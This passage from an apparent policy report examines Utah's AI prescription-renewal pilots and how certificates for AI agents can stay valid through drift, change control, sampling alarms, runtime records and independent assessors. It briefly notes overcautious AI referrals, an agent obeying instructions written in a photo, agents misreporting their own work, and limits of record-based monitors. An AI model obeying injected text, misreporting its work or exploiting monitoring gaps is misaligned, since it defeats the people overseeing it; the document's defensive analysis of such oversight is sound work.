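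Under the agreement, patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. The system then checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. Patients answer questions about whether the medicine works, what side effects they have noticed, what else they take, and what has changed in their health. If the answers fit the system's guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any time, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a doctor.

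The list of drugs has 191 entries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It includes contraceptives and medicines for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and controlled substances such as opioids. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the memo proposes requiring test results before the system renews apixaban, a blood thinner that was on the list, and soon after it first renews chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that was also on it.

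Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed. A patient's full health record would also contain test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes. If a hospital doctor stopped a drug last week, the prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data. The memo acknowledges that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

The office nevertheless decided not to recommend a mandatory check of the full record. It pointed out that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little more information, and that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider whose records the system could fetch. The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, although a pharmacist may know the customer. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit,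 and record the reasons when they refuse.

### How many cases doctors review

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every AI-generated renewal decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every AI-generated renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

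Press reports describe the first phase differently from the signed agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today much the same in April, according to a copy of the article on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). But the agreement's figure is the first 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. The drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the spokesperson may have been describing a later and stricter rule.

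Accounts of the second phase also vary. Fierce Healthcare says the company will check a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not the scores it must reach. By contrast, a clerk who takes the refund exam knows that the pass mark is 64%. The state says that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase, which leaves the state to decide later what counts as consistent safety. Bressman is therefore at least partly right to complain that companies define their own benchmarks and then persuade regulators to accept them.

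### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, when doctors still had to authorise every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew and with 69% of its decisions to pass on a case. Out of 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

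| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor found this appropriate | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor found this too cautious | 9 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The pilot was still in its first phase, so the results come from no more than 250 patients if the state kept to the agreement. With 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would be about 86% to 95%.

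By the most favourable measure, at least one of two doctors approved 97% of the AI's recommendations to renew. But the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If two doctors each independently approved 91% of renewals, at least one would approve 99%, but both would approve only 83%. The second reviews help show whether a disagreement was serious, but a single doctor's 91% approval rate is the better measure of agreement.

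The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they had much the same conflict of interest as trainers who examine their own trainees. Utah has since started an independent review.

An earlier update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page covers about the first three months, during which neither Doctronic nor the public reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

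The system's caution means some patients wait for a doctor unnecessarily. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office welcomed the caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. But the doctors' earlier reviews would then be evidence about a different configuration, and the new one would be most likely to fail in the cases that the old one passed to a doctor.

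### What 250 reviews can show

If doctors review one renewal for each of 250 patients and find no serious errors, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.2% on the rate of serious errors. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a rate of 1.2%, one renewal each for 20,000 patients would result in 240 serious errors.

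An AI that makes a serious error in one renewal out of 1,000 has a 78% chance of completing 250 reviews without one. Another 1,000 clean reviews in the second phase would lower the upper bound on the serious error rate to 0.24%, but the same AI would have a 29% chance of completing all 1,250 reviews without a serious error.

A sample of 250 patients is far too small to assess the AI on individual drugs. If ten patients take blood thinners and all ten renewals are right, the AI could still be wrong in up to 26% of such cases. The per-class rule in the press reports would have given a bound of 1.2% for each class, which is its main advantage. Second and third prescriptions for the same patients add less information than new patients would, because the cases resemble each other.

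In the third phase, doctors will miss most rare errors. If the system renewed 10,000 prescriptions in a month and made ten serious errors, a random 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one. With a 10% sample, the chance would be 65%. Reviewing a larger share of prescriptions for riskier drugs would help, as would complaints and pharmacists' objections.

Residents also treat a limited number of patients before they work alone, but they have already spent years in medical school. An AI has to make up for that with more cases, which is easier for software than for a person. Showing a serious error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews without a serious error. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of a doctor's time, or about six working weeks, so there is no strong economic reason to stop at 250 reviews.

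Supervised practice also has an advantage over simulated tests because the patients, their requests and their mistakes are real. A doctor can stop a bad prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but only if the doctor notices the error.

### Why agreement isn't the same as benefit

Doctors and the AI can agree and both be wrong. The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that their kidneys were failing and the pharmacy data didn't show it, the doctor and the AI would probably both approve the drug, and the case would count as a success. Doctors may also accept a recommendation because a computer made it. Bressman lists this habit, known as automation bias, among the risks of medical AI.

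The AI can also be right when a doctor disagrees. In its application, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 telehealth cases, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI better in 36.1% of them. A simple agreement rate would have counted these as errors. The study covered urgent care, so it provides little evidence about renewals.

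The AI may decide a refill request correctly from the form and still miss a health problem. The American College of Physicians, a professional body, warned the licensing board that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication. A doctor who asks the patient to come in may discover that the old medicine no longer suits them. The AI asks about symptoms but can't examine the patient.

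However, many patients become ill because they stop taking their medicine. The state's memo cites estimates that this causes about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so a quick prescription renewal at midnight could do more good than a careful one three weeks later. The pilot's benefit depends on what its users would have done otherwise. It may help a lot if they would have run out of blood pressure tablets, but it is only a convenience for someone who would have phoned their doctor the next morning.

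The state says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, and it plans to measure most of them in later phases. For a fair test, researchers could offer the AI to a random half of the patients who ask for a renewal. Six months later, they could compare how many in each half still take their medicine, how well it works and how many have been in hospital. Without such a comparison, the AI's results may look good because healthier or better organised people chose to use it, a self-selection problem that the memo mentions.

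### The licensing board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

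The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that practising clinicians had reviewed the plan beforehand and that a doctor still checked every renewal. It also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board is only advisory, so it couldn't stop the pilot itself. The reply answered the board well on the first phase, but the board's concern applies mainly to the third, when most patients will get a renewal that no doctor has seen.

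The objections had some effect. In the May memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, possible symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, recent or planned invasive procedures, and newly started drugs that interact with the blood thinner, such as aspirin. If the patient answered yes to any of these questions, the AI would have to pass the case to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year.

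The memo also addressed Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted these terms removed or not applied to AI renewals. The terms matter because the agreement also weakens professional discipline. A doctor who signs a bad prescription normally risks being disciplined, but the state has promised not to pursue a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, according to TechTarget.

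In June, the Utah Medical Board discussed a working group with the AI office, and representatives of the national federation of medical boards attended. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the federation had guidance for AI that assists doctors, but none for AI that works on its own. The board and the office have since set up the group. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for the board also list an advisory group of clinicians and researchers, including Mello.

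### New pilots in October

Utah has continued to expand the programme. It approved a second renewal pilot, with Legion Health, for psychiatric medicines, and then announced three more pilots in October 2026. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these three could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. Of these, August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither had begun by 8 October.

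The third pilot goes beyond renewals by letting Nolla Health's app issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, based on photographs of the face and answers to set questions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

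A hundred clean reviews give an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. This is weaker than Doctronic's 1.2%, even though choosing a first treatment is usually harder than continuing one. Requiring fewer reviews is easier to defend for acne, because the app can choose only from treatments doctors have approved in advance, offers no tablets and excludes severe cases, so most mistakes should be mild and reversible. The number of reviews should depend on how much harm an error can do, and in this respect Utah's choice is reasonable.

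The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, states that the arrangement is not regulatory approval, in almost the same words as Doctronic's contract. News reports, however, described the arrangement as regulatory approval. Patients could easily mistake permission to run an experiment for a finding that the product is safe.

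*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the programme. Outside evaluation would answer one of the main criticisms of the early results, provided the evaluators can choose which cases to examine and see patients' full records. If they see only what the AI collected, they will miss the same things it missed.

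### Federal or state licences

In the United States, states license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Utah and Doctronic treat renewing prescriptions as medical practice, which would put it under state control. Bressman replies that the system is a device under the FDA's guidance. He also points to the Healthy Technology Act, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe with a state's approval. If the law already allowed this, there would be little need for the bill, which hadn't left committee by April 2026.

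Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Utah's agreements leave federal law in force and make the company responsible for any federal permits. The pilots continue because the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), though the agency could change its position in the future.

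State trials can move faster than federal legislation. Utah could start with a few hundred patients, change the drug list after four months and publish the results, while Congress has yet to pass anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. But each state may use different tests and thresholds, and developers can start wherever the requirements are easiest. The Cicero Institute's bill would increase the risk of developers choosing lenient states, because a state would generally have to recognise another state's full licence unless its regulator could show that the other state's rules protected patients materially less.

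Bressman compares the situation with American medicine before 1910, when a report by the educator Abraham Flexner exposed how much the quality of medical schools varied. States still issue medical licences, but they rely on national exams and training standards. Bergman proposes a similar division of work. A federal office would certify the AI's competence, and its decision would bind the states, which would keep control over supervision, enforcement and what licensed AI may do.

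That division makes sense for evidence that every state needs, such as how often an AI overlooks a dangerous drug combination. Testing this once with 10,000 cases is better than having ten states test it with 1,000 each and draw separate conclusions. But the damage from a wrong federal approval would affect the whole country, so federal approval would need stronger evidence than a trial with 250 patients in Utah. A hospital would still have to check the AI with its own patients, records and staff.

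## Keeping a certificate valid after it is issued

The refund agent's certificate expires on 31 May 2027 or at the first change to its configuration, whichever comes first. The supplier will probably want to change the agent long before May. Even if the configuration stays the same, the test results can go out of date because customers and the shop's other systems change.

### How test results go stale

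Drift is a change in the agent, its tools or its users that makes earlier test results less representative. The most obvious cause is a new model version, but a rewritten instruction or an extra tool can have much the same effect. Changes in data are easier to miss. If the shop's courier starts recording some parcels as "left with neighbour", the agent encounters a delivery status that was not in any of the tests. New users, such as people returning Christmas presents or fraudsters who have found a trick, can also cause drift. Memory of earlier sessions is a further source, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that an agent with such memory may no longer behave as it did when it was approved.

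Many of these changes happen without any decision by the shop. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) lists updated models, out-of-date search indexes, altered tool interfaces and expired permissions. In the paper's example, staff in the legal department of a large aerospace company had built an agent that had begun to handle sensitive work. When somebody asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working properly, nobody knew. People notice when an agent crashes, but if the refund agent loses access to delivery dates, it may keep answering customers politely with less information.

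In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested how GPT-4 had changed between its March and June versions by asking both whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about as good as guessing, since half the numbers were prime. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved on the same task. The June version of GPT-4 also tended to put formatting marks around computer code, and the share of its coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

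These results don't show that GPT-4 had become less capable. Part of the drop on prime numbers came from a weaker response to the request to reason step by step, and the formatting marks around the code are easy to remove. But a shop whose software expected plain code would have had a system that no longer worked, even though the product name and the instructions were the same. Developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model, labelled by date, which prevents such changes until the developer retires that version.

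### Why yearly checks are too slow

A certified clerk typically renews after three years, and an organisation's certifier visits once a year. Both intervals are based on the assumption that change is slow. A clerk may forget a rule or pick up a bad habit, but this usually takes months and colleagues can notice it. An organisation's procedures change just as slowly.

If a supplier updates its agent every month, customers will use about 12 configurations between two yearly visits and 36 in a three-year certification period. The certifier may have tested only one of them. Checking more often helps, and AIUC-1 requires tests every quarter, but an update released the day after a quarterly test could still run untested for three months.

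Scheduled checks remain useful for detecting unannounced changes, such as a slow shift in what customers ask for. For planned changes, the certificate needs a rule that applies before the new version reaches customers.

### Expiry, partial retesting or approval in advance

The simplest rule, used in the refund certificate, is that a certificate ends at every change. Customers then know that the results apply to the version they are using. But a white paper on military software, *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), points out that certifying from scratch after every patch cannot keep pace with weekly updates. For the refund agent, repeating the roughly 30,000 simulated conversations that test for serious failures would cost about $6,000 each time, or $312,000 a year with weekly updates, before paying anyone to check the results.

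If a certificate expires whenever the agent changes, suppliers also have a reason to postpone repairs. Suppose testers discover that the agent obeys instructions written on a shoebox in a photograph. The supplier must either leave the weakness in place or repair it and lose the certificate. A sensible exception would keep the certificate valid after emergency changes that only reduce what the agent may do, such as making it refuse photographs until the certifier has tested the repair.

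Another approach is to retest in proportion to the change. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns AI in physical machines, an updated component may need only local checks if it still keeps its agreed interface with the rest of the system. A change to the boundary between components can undermine several claims at once. For the refund agent, a retesting rule might look like this:

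| Change | Results in doubt | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All | Everything |
| Reworded instructions | Possibly all | A representative sample, plus every case the new wording affects |
| Refund limit cut from $200 to $100 | Handovers to staff | The payment block, and requests between $100 and $200 |
| New courier | Missing parcels and return deadlines | Whole conversations that depend on delivery data |
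| Sales to Canada | None for existing customers | Canadian requests, before the scope widens |

Partial retesting is riskier with a language model than with ordinary software, where engineers can often trace which functions a change affects. A language model processes all its instructions together, so a new sentence about gift cards might change how it handles boots. To look for such side effects, the certifier can run the same 1,000 cases through the old and new versions and have people review only the cases whose outcomes differ. The certifier should also run the old version twice to see how many outcomes differ by chance.

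The hardest part is deciding which changes matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that certificates list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the certifier flag or downgrade a certificate when one of these conditions changes materially. It acknowledges there is no consensus yet on what should trigger recertification. A supplier would prefer a narrow definition of "material", so the certifier should write the list before it knows which changes the supplier plans to make.

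The remaining choice is to approve a planned change before anybody makes it.

### Change control plans for medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI can already submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

The FDA's December 2024 version describes three parts of a plan. The first specifies the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

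A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan can release these changes without another submission. Significant changes outside the plan will probably need a new submission. If a retrained device misses the performance criteria, the manufacturer has departed from the plan. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, which can lead to seizure or a court order. Many American devices reach the market because the FDA finds them equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device's manufacturer must compare it with the version from before any changes under the plan, so that a series of small changes doesn't become the new standard.

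A plan for the refund agent could allow a new model version if it makes no more than four wrong decisions in 1,830 fresh test conversations. Passing this test would support the 0.5% limit on wrong decisions at 95% confidence. But if the supplier tries ten versions whose true error rate is exactly 0.5%, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The plan therefore has to cap the number of attempts, or at least require the supplier to report the failed ones.

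Change control plans work best when the manufacturer knows what it intends to change, such as retraining a scan reader on more scans. A shop cannot describe next year's language model, because another company makes it and may not have started building it. The shop's plan would depend almost entirely on its acceptance criteria, which would have to be about as demanding as the original tests.

US policy on such models is still open. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI and asked for views on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has posted guidance on change control plans for software.

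### Substantial modification in European law

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system counts as a new one after a substantial modification. High-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements that many providers carry out themselves. A substantial modification is a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr (2026) analyses the rule in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

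According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment, even if its current user just keeps using it. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and assessed beforehand don't require a new assessment. When a new assessment is required, the EU's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

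Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion and adds attendance records and video analysis. This is probably a substantial modification, which would give the retailer the legal duties of a provider. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version and the accuracy changes significantly, whether that is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. If an assessor accepts "improved versions of the model" without any performance criteria, almost any later change could fall within the approval.

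Another of Schnurr's examples shows how a rule for single systems can miss the effect of one system on another. In a hospital, one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses these ratings to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first system's vendor makes an approved update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The update slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them. The refund agent would have the same problem if a separate fraud detector changed the scale of its scores.

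The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. A refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, but its certifier could still use the definition of substantial modification.

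### Continuous assurance step by step

Continuous assurance means repeatedly collecting evidence after a certificate is issued, with the power to restrict or withdraw the certificate. It doesn't require constantly rerunning every test. *R-BED* (2026) divides the work into reviews on fixed dates, continuous monitoring, scheduled attempts to break the safeguards, and reassessment after particular events. The intervals it suggests are only illustrative, and there is little evidence yet about which intervals work best.

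Keeping a certificate valid starts with a dependency map, a list of everything the agent needs. For the refund agent, this includes the model, the instructions, the order database, the courier's data, the returns policy, the payment system and the staff who take over difficult cases. Each item needs an owner who will report changes to it. Without the map, the shop may not realise that a new courier can affect refunds.

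The certifier and the shop use the map to derive minimum conditions for using the agent, which Levy and Berger call a readiness contract. The order database must respond, the agent must be using returns policy no. 7, and the payment system must block a trial refund of $201. The agent must also decide twenty standard requests correctly, and a named person must be on duty to receive alarms.

Software can then check these conditions every night and after each known change. According to the Singapore Consensus, such monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports. An agent that has misunderstood the gift-card rule will probably report that it handled the gift cards correctly.

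Nightly checks can detect a missing database but not slightly worse judgement, so people also need to review a random sample of real conversations. They can add conversations on risky topics, such as bank reversals, if they count these separately from the random sample.

The certifier also has to decide in advance which results will raise an alarm. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a strict rule for certifying that two agents use a term in the same way. At set intervals, the system tests each term on recent cases and revokes its certification if the upper bound on the error rate exceeds a threshold. Under a rule like this, the supplier of a refund agent would have to prove repeatedly that the agent is within its error limit. A monthly sample of 300 conversations with no wrong decisions has an upper bound of about 1%, so an agent certified to a 0.5% limit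 would lose its certificate without having made a mistake in the sample. An alarm that waits for evidence of deterioration avoids this, but lets a bad agent run for longer. A certifier could use the strict rule at renewal, with a large enough sample, and the deterioration alarm between renewals.

Finally, someone must act on the alarm. The shop could return to the last certified version, lower the refund limit from $200 to $50, or send one kind of request to staff. If the cause is still unknown, the certifier can suspend the certificate, and withdraw it if the supplier doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the previous version available is particularly useful, because switching back takes minutes and can be done before anyone understands the fault.

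Levy and Berger built a prototype that covers part of this process. It is a customised chatbot that checks descriptions of other agents for problems. They tried it on six scenarios they had written. In four, which had problems such as a missing document or an agent without an owner, it correctly judged the agent not ready. In the other two, it correctly reported that it lacked the evidence to decide. This shows that the idea can work in simple cases, but the trial did not measure how many real faults the prototype would find or how often it would raise false alarms. The chatbot also depends on a language model, so it can drift too.

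### Permissions that follow the evidence

Withdrawing an AI agent's certificate on paper doesn't stop the agent from making a payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposed connecting an agent's permissions directly to the evidence that supports them. When the evidence no longer applies, software would automatically reduce the permissions within limits the owner has set.

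Shajari distinguishes between valid evidence and applicable evidence. The refund agent's autumn test results are still valid in January because they correctly describe how it handled autumn requests, but they may not apply when many customers are returning unwanted presents. The system could then let the agent keep answering questions about returns but require staff approval for refunds on gifts.

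Each set of permissions has a version number, and every approved action carries the number of the version it was approved under. Suppose the agent approves a $150 refund at noon and the payment waits in a queue. At 12:01, an alarm lowers the limit to $50. An ordinary queue might still pay the $150, but under Shajari's scheme the payment system rejects the refund because its version number is out of date, and someone has to authorise it again.

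The prototype controlled an agent that traded shares through a simulated broker. When Shajari replaced the agent's model, the software reduced its permissions. When the market left the conditions covered by the earlier evaluation, the order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated trades for a person to approve. The permissions returned when the market returned to normal. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the permissions, as intended. In another test, the software approved an order, the permissions then changed, and the software blocked the order before it reached the broker.

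These tests checked whether the rules worked as written. Shajari had told the software which evidence depended on the model and on market conditions, so the tests don't show that it would detect a dependency nobody had listed. They also didn't involve a real broker, so they don't rule out an order slipping through between the last check and the trade. The result also depends on the owner's policy. With the same evidence and market change, a more tolerant policy allowed live trading to continue, with orders of up to $5,000.

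### What runtime records can prove

When something goes wrong, the certifier needs to know which configuration was running. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, describes TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open standard for recording this. The security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute, and the non-profit Linux Foundation now oversees it.

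A TRACE record links the computing environment, the software that ran, the policies in force, the kinds of data involved and the tools the agent used. Special functions in the processor help to produce the record, and a cryptographic signature makes later changes detectable. The shop can therefore check whether the supplier ran the certified version on 3 January without relying on the supplier's own account. This is an improvement on ordinary logs, which the company that runs the system can usually edit.

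However, the certified version can run exactly as approved and still refuse a refund to a customer who is owed one. The record also covers only the parts of the system that produce this kind of evidence. If the agent sends its requests to a language model on another company's servers, that company would have to provide records too.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that records cannot always show whether an agent kept to its goal. If an agent keeps to its goal in one run and departs from it in another, but both runs leave identical records, a monitor that has only the records must give both runs the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them. For example, the refund agent might pay $80 to the card saved in a customer's account. The record would look the same whether the card belonged to the customer or to a thief who changed the account details last week. More detailed records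 would settle this case, but others would remain. The argument rules out complete certainty from such records, but not useful estimates of how often particular kinds of failure occur.

### How quickly a sample reveals a change

Suppose a supplier's refund agent handles 10,000 tasks a day for several shops and gets 0.1% of them wrong. An unannounced change then raises the error rate to 0.5% overnight, so the agent makes 50 wrong decisions a day instead of 10.

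The supplier has people review a random sample of tasks and keeps the running score from Wald's sequential test. Each wrong decision adds 1.61 and each correct one subtracts 0.004, but the supplier never lets the score fall below zero. Otherwise, months of good work would build up a large negative score, and the agent would have to make many mistakes before anyone noticed. This method is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. If the supplier sets the alarm at a score of 5, four wrong decisions within about 360 reviews will trigger it.

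Starting from a score of zero, the alarm comes after an average of about 1,140 reviews at the higher failure rate. How long that takes depends on how many tasks people review each day:

| | 1% reviewed | 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average time to alarm | 11.4 days | 1.1 days |
| Extra wrong decisions by then | 455 | 45 |
| Work, at three minutes per review | 5 hours a day | 50 hours a day |
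| Cost, at $30 an hour | $150 a day | $1,500 a day |
| Average time between false alarms | 2.8 years | 3.4 months |

Reviewing 10% instead of 1% prevents about 410 wrong decisions each time such a change happens, but costs an extra $1,350 a day, or about $490,000 a year. If one such change happens each year, the supplier pays about $1,200 for each wrong decision it prevents, which is far too much if the typical mistake concerns an $80 pair of boots.

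A better plan is to review 10% for three days after each known update and 1% the rest of the time. With monthly updates, the extra cost is about $49,000 a year. If one of those updates causes the fault, each wrong decision prevented costs about $120. The plan doesn't detect problems from unannounced changes any sooner, which is another reason to keep the dependency map up to date.

How soon the alarm is raised depends on the number of tasks reviewed, not the percentage. A shop with only 1,000 tasks a day must review one in ten, or 100 a day, to raise the alarm in 11 days. Sampling is also too slow to detect a rise in serious failures. If these rose from 0.01% to 0.05% of tasks, the alarm would take about 11,400 reviews, or almost four months at 100 a day. Software should therefore check every payment for the wrong amount or recipient, and people should review the decisions that need judgement.

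### False alarms, late harms and missing complaints

With 1,000 reviews a day, a healthy agent would set off three or four false alarms a year. If the supplier responded to each one by passing all the work to people, those people would have to handle 10,000 tasks a day, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each. After a few such days, the supplier might start ignoring alarms. Raising the threshold from 5 to about 7.3 would reduce false alarms to about one every three years and delay a real alarm by only 0.6 days, from 1.1 to 1.7. The supplier could also respond in stages, first reading another 1,000 conversations and restricting the agent only if those confirm a problem.

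Reviewers' mistakes can do more harm than chance variation. If they wrongly mark 0.5% of good decisions as failures, a healthy agent will seem to have a failure rate of 0.6%, and the alarm will go off within a couple of weeks although nothing has changed. A second person should therefore confirm each failure before it counts. Missed failures are harder to notice. If reviewers check 1% of tasks and catch only 60% of the wrong decisions among them, the average time to an alarm rises from 11 days to about 30.

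Some harms are not visible on the day they happen. A buyer may not discover that a refund went to somebody else until the next bank statement. If a failure becomes visible only after 30 days, an alarm based on it comes at least 30 days late, which in the example above means another 1,200 wrong decisions. The supplier can review a sample of old cases again after two months to find out how many failures the first review missed, though this won't speed up the alarm.

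Complaints can help because they come from all customers, not just a sample. If one wrongly treated customer in ten complains, the change would raise complaints from about one a day to five, and somebody would probably notice within a week. But customers who receive too much money or have given up on a $40 refund rarely complain. If the agent starts refusing people politely and convincingly, complaints may even fall.

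Mystery shoppers can find some of these unreported failures. The certifier buys boots under an ordinary name, returns a pair with a split sole and checks whether the money arrives. It already knows that a refund is due, so it doesn't need a customer to notice the mistake. Real purchases are too expensive for measuring a failure rate of 0.1%, but even 50 a month would be likely to reveal a fault that affects one return in ten.

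## Choosing who certifies and who pays

When monitoring shows that the refund agent has got worse, somebody has to decide whether to suspend its certificate. The supplier loses sales if the certificate is suspended. The certifier may also lose a client if the supplier chose it, pays its fees and can pick another certifier next year. The value of a certificate therefore depends on who issues it as well as on the tests behind it.

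### Five possible assessors

| Assessor | Access to the agent | Skill | Independence | Who bears the cost of a wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything it built, but often not the underlying model | Knows the agent best | None | Users, and the developer if they sue or leave |
| Private auditor paid by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Needs the client's repeat business | Mostly those who relied on the report |
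| Accredited body | Set by the contract and the scheme's rules | A higher body checks it | A higher body checks it, but the client usually still pays | Those who relied on it, and sometimes the body |
| Insurer | Can make access a condition of cover | Good at pricing losses, new to agents | Loses money on bad agents, but earns money by selling policies | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy |
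| State regulator | Can demand it, if the law says so | Competes with developers for experts | Needs no fees from clients, but faces political pressure | The public |

A developer's own assessment may be enough for an agent that only tells customers the opening hours, but not for one that makes payments, because the developer has too much to gain from a good result.

A private auditor is more independent of the supplier but may see less. The supplier might give it a test account and withhold the records of earlier failures. Accreditation helps guard against incompetent auditors and obvious conflicts of interest, such as selling advice to the company under audit. But it usually doesn't change who pays, so a strict auditor can still lose clients to a lenient one.

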